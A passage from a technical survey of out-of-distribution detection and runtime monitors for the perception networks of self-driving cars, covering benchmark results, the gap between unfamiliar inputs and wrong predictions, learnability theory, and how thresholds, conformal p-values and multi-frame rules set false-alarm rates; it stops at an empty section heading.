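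The table gives AUROC in percent for the methods described above and for ASH, which removes the smaller features and rescales the rest. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all training pictures, so features unrelated to the classes count for less.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
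| Softmax score | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
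| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

The plain softmax score is about as good as energy at detecting near-OOD pictures on both data sets. For far-OOD pictures, energy is clearly better only on ImageNet. Maximum logit and energy give almost the same results because their values are close. With 1,000 classes, the log-sum-exp used in the energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most 6.9.

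### Why the rankings change

Zhang and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. In the table, ASH is the best method on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours beat the softmax score on near-OOD images by 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 but trail it by 4.9 for ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so some of the change between these tests may come from the network rather than the data. When they replaced the ResNet-50 with two transformers, ASH and ReAct performed much worse, while relative Mahalanobis performed better. They suspect that most scores were designed around the features of convolutional networks. An engineer who changes the network therefore has to compare the detectors again.

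How well outlier exposure works depends on how closely its training outliers resemble the test outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it had the highest AUROC of all methods on near-OOD pictures, 88.3 percent, compared with 80.3 for the softmax score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training outliers, which resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD pictures its AUROC was 81.4 percent, and several methods that used no training outliers did better.

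Training can improve detection even without outliers. AugMix mixes altered copies of each training picture to make a network more robust. Combined with ASH, it raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2 to 82.2 percent, the highest figure in the study. One possible reason is that varied training pictures discourage the network from relying on superficial patterns that unfamiliar pictures may share.

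Detectors also differ in speed. The softmax score, maximum logit and ReAct add almost nothing to the network's running time. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, nearest neighbours and ASH were among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer, so they may be too slow for a car's computer.

Another test, full-spectrum detection, adds blurred, noisy and restyled pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the familiar data. A good detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog if the network was trained to recognize dogs. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points. With the softmax score, it dropped from 76.0 to 60.8 percent, because many altered pictures of known classes scored as low as pictures of unknown ones. This test is closer to driving conditions than the standard one, since rain and low light are much more common on the road than unfamiliar kinds of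 objects.

### Detectors built on large pretrained models

CLIP is a network trained on pictures and their captions. It converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared, so engineers can create a classifier by writing the names of the classes. Its OOD score works like the softmax score, with similarities in place of logits:

$$S_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{\cos(v, t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v, t_j)/\tau}}$$

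where $v$ represents the picture, $t_i$ represents the name of class $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If the picture matches none of the names much better than the others, the score is high.

In the 2023 tests, Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same basic design. CLIP was substantially better on far-OOD pictures, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. They thought it was too early to judge, because most existing detectors didn't work with CLIP and the one made for it was no more advanced than the softmax score.

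They also tested DINOv2, which learns from a very large number of unlabeled pictures. With a simple classifier trained on its features, it beat the ordinary network in every comparison. The training data for these large models may have included many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects, so "OOD" often means only that an object is missing from the classifier's list of classes.

Li and colleagues' 2025 study included a much larger version of DINOv2. They again trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to estimate the best possible result. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unknown classes, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better. The best of the six detection scores they tried, none of which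 was fitted using the unfamiliar pictures, did worse than the linear classifier at every model size. Larger models learned more of the features needed to distinguish unknown classes, but on this data set the improvement with size was very slow.

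## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions are different things

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD measure how well a detector tells familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, whereas a car's monitor is meant to stop the car from acting on wrong labels. Flagging an unfamiliar object serves that purpose when the object belongs to none of the network's classes, because any label the network gives it is wrong. But a detector of unfamiliar pictures can also flag a car in strange light that the network recognises correctly, and miss an ordinary daytime scene that the network mislabels.

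### Three regions of input space

Dario and colleagues describe the difference with three regions in the space of all possible inputs:

- The operational design domain (ODD) contains every picture that fits the written conditions in which the system is meant to work.
- The in-distribution region contains the pictures that could have come from the distribution behind the training data.
- The model scope contains the pictures that one particular network gets right.

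Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x \in X : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $X$ is the set of all inputs and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. Two networks trained on the same data share an in-distribution region but have different scopes, because they make different mistakes. Retraining a network also changes its scope, so engineers have to test the monitor again.

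Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training pictures is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign. The network may also fail to learn a sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Dario and colleagues would call this last failure an in-distribution error, while Hodge and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution with respect to the model.

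The table shows some invented examples for a car whose ODD excludes snow.

| Picture | Network's label | In the ODD | In-distribution | In the model scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car at noon | Car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car at noon | Road | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car in unusual evening light | Car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tiger on the road | Person | Yes | No | No |
| Car in a snowstorm | Car | No | No | Yes |

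Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution region and the model scope inside the ODD, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Only 64 percent of the training pictures in their runway data set met their specified ODD. They also leave out correct answers outside the ODD, like the one in the snowstorm, because the network should never receive such pictures. Although the label in the snowstorm is right, the engineers have no evidence that the next one will be if nobody has tested the network in snow.

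They assign a type of monitor to each region. An ODD monitor checks whether written rules are met, often using data from other sensors, such as the vehicle's position. An OOD monitor examines only the input and its surrounding data. A model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's features or outputs. By these definitions, most detectors that researchers call OOD detectors are model-scope monitors. Dario and colleagues argue that unusual features may come from an unusual picture or from the network's error in processing an ordinary one, and that the monitor can't distinguish between the two.

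### Bright cats and ordinary frogs

Guérin and colleagues illustrate both kinds of mismatch with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They brightened the test pictures in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 37.9 percent at the highest setting. At that setting, the network still classified one of the cats correctly, so an OOD monitor that rejected the picture would have discarded a correct prediction. The network also labelled a frog as a ship in an unaltered test picture, which an OOD monitor should accept because the picture is familiar.

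Even very good networks often make errors on in-distribution inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues compiled their survey, the best ImageNet classifier correctly classified about 91 percent of test pictures, which researchers treat as in-distribution. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the network, can cause further errors that a familiarity check may miss.

The brightened pictures also show how hard it is to define "unfamiliar". The network was still right 80.4 percent of the time at the second brightness setting, and the data don't show whether such pictures should count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues question whether the label "dog" still applies to the brightest picture of a dog. They also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test pictures almost never lie geometrically between the training pictures. By a strict standard, only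 the training pictures are certain to be in-distribution.

Asking people to decide doesn't fully solve this. One data set contains only pictures that two people independently judged to be outside ImageNet's classes. Guérin and colleagues object that what people find difficult may be easy for a network, and that this selection leaves out the less clear cases.

Li and colleagues show with another example that whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on which differences matter to the user. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. A density model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat, so dogs look much more unusual. If the user wants to detect other animals, the model should ignore breeds and learn only how common cats and dogs are.

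Guérin and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this ambiguity by defining a set of pictures as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition could help engineers notice that a car's perception is getting worse over several weeks, but they can't use it to decide whether a single picture is OOD.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a car would still make if its OOD detector were perfect. They used three familiar data sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, and paired each with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial changes. They tested two network designs on each pair, which gave 54 scenarios.

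For this part, the researchers simulated a detector that rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one. They did not need a real detector because they already knew which set each picture came from. They then compared the simulated detector's decisions with the network's errors.

Even for new classes, where the detector should do best, it typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. For altered pictures, it missed a larger share and also rejected many pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some errors, because it accepts every familiar picture, including those the network mislabels, but the experiment shows how large the share of errors missed is.

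The accuracies for the brightened pictures illustrate this. The table assumes a test on the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test pictures and 10,000 brightened copies. The ResNet-34 makes 630 errors on the originals.

| Brightness setting | Accuracy on brightened copies | Errors a perfect OOD detector catches | Correct labels it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.4% | 1,960 of 2,590 (76%) | 8,040 |
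| 3 | 55.2% | 4,480 of 5,110 (88%) | 5,520 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 6,210 of 6,840 (91%) | 3,790 |

At setting 2, the detector would reject about four correct labels for every error it caught.

The share of missed errors also depends on how many test pictures are unfamiliar. If the network has an error rate $e$ on familiar pictures and a share $\pi$ of all pictures show unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector catches

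$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)e}$$

of the errors. With $e = 0.063$ and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, that is 94 percent. If only one picture in 100 shows an unknown class, it falls to 14 percent. Unknown objects are probably much rarer than that on most roads, so tests with large unfamiliar sets make OOD detection look more protective than it would be in a car. This counts every error equally, however, and failing to recognise a tiger may matter more than confusing a car with a truck.

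### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. It avoids having to define familiarity, and it needs no new data, because researchers can use their existing labelled test sets to see which predictions are wrong.

Whether monitors are scored on catching errors or on catching unfamiliar pictures affects which one looks best. The comparison covered six monitors across the 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis score, a box monitor, the softmax score, energy, and the last two combined with ReAct. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at catching unfamiliar pictures. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the monitors were scored on errors. An engineer who relied on an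 OOD benchmark could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

These comparisons are limited because they used only small pictures. Also, for every monitor except the box monitor, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best results on the test data, whereas a car's engineers would have to set the threshold in advance.

Judging a monitor by errors also changes how to build it. Many monitors learn what is normal from the whole training set, including pictures that the network gets wrong. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and their features tended to lie far from those of the other pictures in their class, so a box that includes them has to be much larger. Leaving them out takes almost no extra effort and slightly raised the average share of errors the box monitor caught, from 75 to 77 percent. The share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about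 68 percent, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, uses the same standard. A good monitor, by this standard, rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the pictures are in-distribution.

The type of input still matters when a monitor is judged by the errors it catches. A monitor may catch most errors in fog and few on unknown objects, and a single overall figure would hide the difference. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors against every threat identified in the safety analysis. Guérin and colleagues also want unfamiliar pictures in these tests, and note that researchers who study error detection rarely include them.

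### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

Li and colleagues also think that OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, but they want to keep the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their argument has five steps:

1. An OOD detector should estimate how likely it is that an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A classifier trained only on its own classes has no reason to learn features that separate those classes from anything else.
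3. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs measure whether it is uncertain about which of its labels to give.
4. Detectors based on its features measure whether they are far from the features of the training pictures.
5. An unfamiliar input can have a certain label and ordinary features, while a familiar one can have an uncertain label or unusual features. A better formula for the score can't remove this mismatch.

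Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of them as trucks, apparently because some features of dogs matched those that separate trucks from cars. Its confidence on dogs was almost the same as on real trucks, so no detector based on confidence could have separated the two groups.

A familiar picture can still have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label can be correct. Networks were much less certain about these pictures than about other ImageNet pictures. Output-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these multi-object pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from unknown classes.

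The output-based scores also accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures in the tests of 14 ImageNet networks. The softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent, but results varied widely between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 85 percent of the unfamiliar pictures with a ResNet-18 and 45 percent with the largest DINOv2 model.

Li and colleagues found a similar failure in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar examples, the output-based scores also accepted about 95 percent of the examples from a data set based on image captions, which is no better than accepting inputs at random.

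The evidence for the fourth step includes the network whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, where the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues compare detectors with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, to find out how much of such a failure is due to the features rather than the score.

The paper treats the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no feature-based detector could avoid. If the oracle reached 0.90 and a detector 0.75, the paper would count 0.10 of the detector's 0.25 shortfall as irreducible and attribute the other 0.15 to the detector itself. The irreducible part is only an estimate, because the oracle is linear.

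For the vision transformers tested, choosing the most useful feature directions closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. The features therefore contained information that the ordinary detector did not use, although finding those directions required the unfamiliar pictures.

### Two attempted remedies

Outlier exposure is meant to supply the missing information during training. When Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, it improved detection on most of the unfamiliar data sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

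The network's accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and it fell by more than 10 percent under covariate shift. The size of the drop probably depends on which outliers are used in training and how much weight they get, and this experiment tested only one combination.

Li and colleagues also argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty become less useful as the training set grows. They say a Bayesian model trained on unlimited familiar data would become certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero for every input. Tigers would still be unfamiliar if the training data contained none, so epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity can't be the same thing.

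One experiment used a single linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an existing network. A Laplace approximation estimated the uncertainty about the layer's weights. With more training pictures, this uncertainty shrank and out-of-distribution detection got worse, until it was nearly as poor as with a single fixed set of weights.

The argument is weaker for whole networks, because even unlimited data may not determine all their weights. Suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 3, and one part of the network computes $w \times \max(0, x - 5)$. This part outputs zero for every training input, whatever the value of $w$, so no amount of such data can determine $w$. Networks with different values of $w$ would still disagree at $x = 10$. In the ensembles that Fellaji and colleagues tested, disagreement on CIFAR-10 also often did not fall as the training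 set grew. Li and colleagues are right that epistemic uncertainty concerns an input's label rather than its origin, but their experiment doesn't show that ensembles always become worse detectors with more data.

### What learning theory permits

Li and colleagues criticise particular kinds of detector. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically the more general question of whether any method could learn, from familiar examples alone, to recognise inputs from unknown classes.

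In their setup, an algorithm $A$ receives a training set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and chooses a classifier from a fixed family $H$. The classifier can give an input one of the known labels or reject it as unfamiliar. During operation it receives a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. OOD detection is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \leq \epsilon(n)$$

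for every mixture under consideration, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. $R_D$ is the average loss on the mixture. The left side compares the classifier that the algorithm chooses, averaged over possible training sets, with the best one in the family.

The proportion of unfamiliar inputs, $\alpha$, is unknown during training. The average loss of any classifier $h$ is

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

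where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every value of $\alpha$. In effect, the family must contain classifiers that do as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time.

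This requirement arises because the algorithm's training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, so its choice can't depend on how common they will be. Its average loss plotted against $\alpha$ is therefore a straight line. When the best choice changes with $\alpha$, the lowest possible loss forms a bent line, which a straight line can't match everywhere.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs causes such a bend. Suppose 20 percent of familiar pictures and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones show the same kinds of indistinct shape, and all the other pictures are easy. If the network labels the familiar shapes correctly, accepting the shapes causes no errors on familiar pictures but a 20 percent error rate on unfamiliar ones. Rejecting them causes a 20 percent error rate on familiar pictures and no errors on unfamiliar ones. If 10 percent of all pictures are unfamiliar, accepting the shapes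 gives an overall error rate of 2 percent and rejecting them gives 18 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, the two figures swap. The training pictures are all familiar, so they don't show how common unfamiliar ones will be.

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable if every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, except for trivial families of classifiers. It can also be unlearnable when the two kinds of input never overlap. They prove this, under some further mild conditions, for families with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is normally enough to make learning possible.

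Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable. For fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-10 pictures, so the condition alone gives little indication of how many examples a real detector needs. In practice, they expect detection to succeed when unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors and again finds both impossible and learnable cases.

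Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, respond that existing theory is highly pessimistic even though detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which broadly requires one number of training examples to be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under this weaker requirement, and they provide algorithms for every setting they find learnable. The weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer who doesn't know which case applies and so can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

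The impossibility theorems show that no method can succeed in every case, but a particular detector may still work on a particular road. They also help explain why feature overlap is so hard to overcome. Familiar and unfamiliar pictures that look different can still have overlapping features in the network's final layer, and some detectors receive only those features.

### Whether an imperfect detector is still useful

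Some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe matter less if the aim is to catch errors. When an ImageNet picture shows several objects, an alarm counts as a mistake in an OOD test because the picture is familiar, but in a car, uncertainty about the label may be a good reason for caution. A monitor that misses a dog confidently labeled as a truck fails by either standard, because the input is unfamiliar and the prediction is wrong.

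Li and colleagues acknowledge that many users would rather have a network that works well despite changes in light and weather than a detector that flags them. They add that designers try to make a network's predictions insensitive to these changes, so those predictions are a poor way to detect them.

Detecting unknown objects can be useful even though no detector can avoid some error. An FPR95 of 66.5 percent means that out of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, the detector flags 335 that the car would otherwise have treated as ordinary. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar pictures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the car does when a picture is flagged and on its other protections. If a separate laser check misses 5 percent of unknown obstacles, and its misses are unrelated to the detector's, both will miss only about 3.3 percent of them. But a detector that misses about two thirds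 of unfamiliar pictures doesn't justify claiming that the car will recognise unknown objects.

The premise that a classifier has information only about its own classes is also less accurate for networks with broad pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Some of the best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Li and colleagues treat these networks as a special case because they had probably already learned about the "unfamiliar" classes during pretraining. This overlap is a flaw in a test of OOD detection, but it would be an advantage in a car if pretraining on pictures of animals helped the network detect a tiger. That would still provide no evidence that the network could detect objects missing from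 the pretraining data too.

Checking whether inputs are familiar also matters regardless of how many errors it reveals. Engineers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only on labelled pictures, and the results support conclusions only about similar conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), so a system needs a way to recognise when it has left it. Even if the network labels an unfamiliar picture correctly, the tests behind the safety case may no longer apply to the pictures that follow.

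## From a score to an alarm and a response

A monitor's score has no effect until engineers choose a threshold and decide what the car does when a picture exceeds it. They usually set the threshold with held-out data, which are pictures from normal operating conditions that they didn't use for training:

1. Run the monitor on the held-out pictures and sort them by score.
2. Decide what share of ordinary pictures the monitor may reject, such as 5 percent.
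3. Set the threshold at the score that only 5 percent of these pictures exceed.

Setting the threshold on held-out pictures fixes the false-alarm rate for similar pictures, but the share of dangerous pictures that the monitor misses depends on how high they score. Li and colleagues' tests showed that this share can differ widely between networks even if their thresholds all accept 95 percent of familiar pictures.

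*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) argues that engineers should set the threshold based on false alarms alone. Balancing false alarms against missed dangers would require examples of those dangers, and the examples engineers have may not represent what the car will meet.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compares several ways of building the data set used to choose a threshold. Monitors whose thresholds were chosen without knowledge of the threat did not perform as well as those tuned with it. Adding generic examples of threats to the data set could even make a monitor worse. For example, if the added pictures are so strange that even a very high threshold catches them, the chosen threshold might be too high to catch subtler threats. The results also cast doubt on published evaluations that tuned thresholds on data similar to the test set.

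### False alarms per hour

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows something unfamiliar, the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar frames, and the detector catches 40 percent of unfamiliar ones.

| Frames | Number per hour | Flagged | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 35,964 | 1,798 | 34,166 |
| Unfamiliar | 36 | 14 | 22 |

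Only about one alarm in 126 is true. If $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar frames, $c$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Catching every unfamiliar frame would raise this share only from 0.8 to 2 percent, because familiar frames are much more common. A threshold that accepts 99.9 percent of familiar frames would cut false alarms to 36 an hour but would also catch fewer unfamiliar frames.

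### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any OOD score into a number with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare the score of a new picture $x$ with the scores of $n$ familiar pictures held out for calibration. The p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \geq S(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

where the count covers the calibration pictures that score at least as high as the new one. Suppose nine calibration pictures have scores of 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.62. A new picture with a score of 0.40 has two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 3/10, or 0.3. A score of 0.70 is higher than all nine and gives 1/10. Since no picture can get a p-value below 0.1, nine calibration pictures are too few for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which requires at least 19.

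If the new picture is familiar, then for every limit $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(p(X) \leq t) \leq t$$

so a monitor that flags p-values of 0.05 or less has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The reason is that a new familiar picture is equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ scores, apart from ties. This holds for any score, even a random number, so the guarantee says nothing about how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor catches.

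The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. Independent pictures from the same distribution meet this condition. If engineers collected all the calibration pictures at midday, pictures taken at dusk could rank near the top far more often than 5 percent of the time, even if the network recognises everything in them.

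The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, but they have only one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees weak for this reason. With 99 calibration pictures and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, about one set in ten would give a true rate above 8 percent.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lowers the limit so that the false-alarm rate stays within its target with a chosen probability. For a 90 percent probability that the rate is at most 5 percent, the limit has to fall from 0.05 to 0.02 with 99 calibration pictures, but only to about 0.047 with 9,999. A larger calibration set therefore lets the monitor detect more out-of-distribution pictures with the same guarantee, but it doesn't help if conditions on the road have changed.

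### Combining frames

A tiger usually stays in view for many frames, so a monitor can wait for several flags before raising an alarm. Suppose it divides the drive into one-second windows and raises an alarm if it flags at least four of the ten frames in a window. If each ordinary frame had an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about 0.1 percent of ordinary windows, or 3.7 times an hour.

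If the detector flagged each frame of an unfamiliar object independently with a probability of 40 percent, the rule would catch 62 percent of the unfamiliar objects that fill a whole window. The 36 unfamiliar frames an hour would correspond to 3.6 such objects, so there would be about 2.2 true alarms for every 3.7 false ones. The rule would delay alarms by up to a second.

Neighbouring frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. Glare that raises the score in one frame will probably raise it in the next. If the detector always flagged either all ten frames in a window or none, the rule would give 180 false alarms an hour and catch only 40 percent of the objects. In the worst case, the 1,800 false flags would always come in groups of four within a window, giving 450 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore need to count the alarms over complete held-out drives, rather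 than calculate them from the single-frame rate.

A monitor's own rules can create further dependence between its checks. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. It checks windows of engine data and adds only those that pass to the history used for later checks, so one rejection can lead to a run of rejections. In one setting, a threshold meant to reject 5 percent of normal windows rejected 14 percent, and a tenth of the engines had about a third or more of their windows rejected. Calibrating on complete engine histories brought the rejection rate below 5 percent.

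P-values that share a calibration set are also dependent, even if the new pictures are independent. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's test, which combines many p-values into one decision. With three times as many new pictures as calibration pictures, the false-alarm rate was 20.5 percent instead of the nominal 5 percent. Their formula gives only 5.1 percent for ten new pictures and 1,000 calibration pictures, so the problem mainly affects monitors that combine evidence over long periods.

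### Limiting false alarms over a whole drive

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. If frames are independent and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this risk reaches 40 percent after one second, or ten frames. Dividing 5 percent by the 36,000 frames in an hour gives a per-frame rate of about 1.4 in a million, which would keep the risk below 5 percent for the hour, whatever the dependence between frames. But a conformal p-value can be that small only with at least about 720,000 calibration pictures.

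Another approach is to accumulate evidence. Start with a value of 1 and update it after each frame. With the rates used above, a flag multiplies the value by 0.40/0.05 = 8, because flags are eight times as common on unfamiliar frames. A frame without a flag multiplies it by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. On ordinary frames the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 0.63 \approx 1$$

so the value has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 on an ordinary drive is at most 1/20, however long the drive lasts. Two flags in a row at the start give 64 and trigger the alarm.

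This guarantee holds even with some dependence between frames, provided the chance of a false flag never exceeds 5 percent, whatever happened in the earlier frames. Lingering glare would break this condition. The rule is also slow to raise an alarm after a long ordinary stretch. After ten frames without a flag, the value is only 0.01, and an alarm then takes four flags in a row. Restarting the count would restore the rule's speed, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

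*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) checks a learned function meant to show that a machine will stay out of unsafe states. If enough evidence accumulates against the function, an alarm can trigger a predefined intervention. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests related monitors in 148 cases where the model of normal behaviour was valid. With 300 runs per case, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the limit in all 148. Such monitors need a valid model of how normal data change over time, which is much harder to build for street scenes.

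### Risk and coverage

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor accept fewer predictions but usually leaves fewer errors among them. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. For a threshold $t$ and an uncertainty score $u$,

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } u(x) < t}{\text{number of pictures}}$$

$$\text{risk}(t) = \frac{\text{number of errors with } u(x) < t}{\text{number of pictures with } u(x) < t}$$

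Engineers can plot risk against coverage for every threshold and look for the highest coverage at an acceptable risk. Weiss and Tonella report the same information as an acceptance rate, which equals coverage, and a "supervised accuracy", which equals one minus the risk. They combine the two in the S-score, their harmonic mean:

$$S_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{accuracy} + \text{coverage}}$$

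The table shows three points on the curve for one network tested on distorted handwritten digits, with the softmax score as the monitor. The formula gives the S-score without a monitor.

| False-alarm target on ordinary digits | Coverage | Risk | $S_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 1 percent | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 10 percent | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

The S-score is highest without a monitor, even though the network then misclassifies almost a quarter of the digits. By default, the score weights accuracy and coverage equally, which makes little sense if errors can injure someone. Weiss and Tonella also provide a version with adjustable weights.

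A monitor can exceed its false-alarm target when conditions change. With the 10 percent target, the monitor rejected about 92 percent of the network's errors on the distorted digits, but also about 38 percent of the correct answers.

### Why AUROC alone can't choose a monitor

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a car uses only one, usually one with a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores half of all dangerous frames above every ordinary frame, and scores the other half no differently from ordinary frames. Monitor B's scores for dangerous frames are spread evenly across the upper half of the ordinary range. Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.75.

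| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Caught by A | Caught by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1,800 | 52.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 50.05% | 0.2% |

Monitor B is almost useless at any false-alarm rate a driver would tolerate. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare dangerous frames are, so Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision, which does. Neither measure distinguishes a missed pedestrian from a harmless mistake or accounts for the effect of braking when nothing is wrong.

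### Weiss and Tonella's comparison

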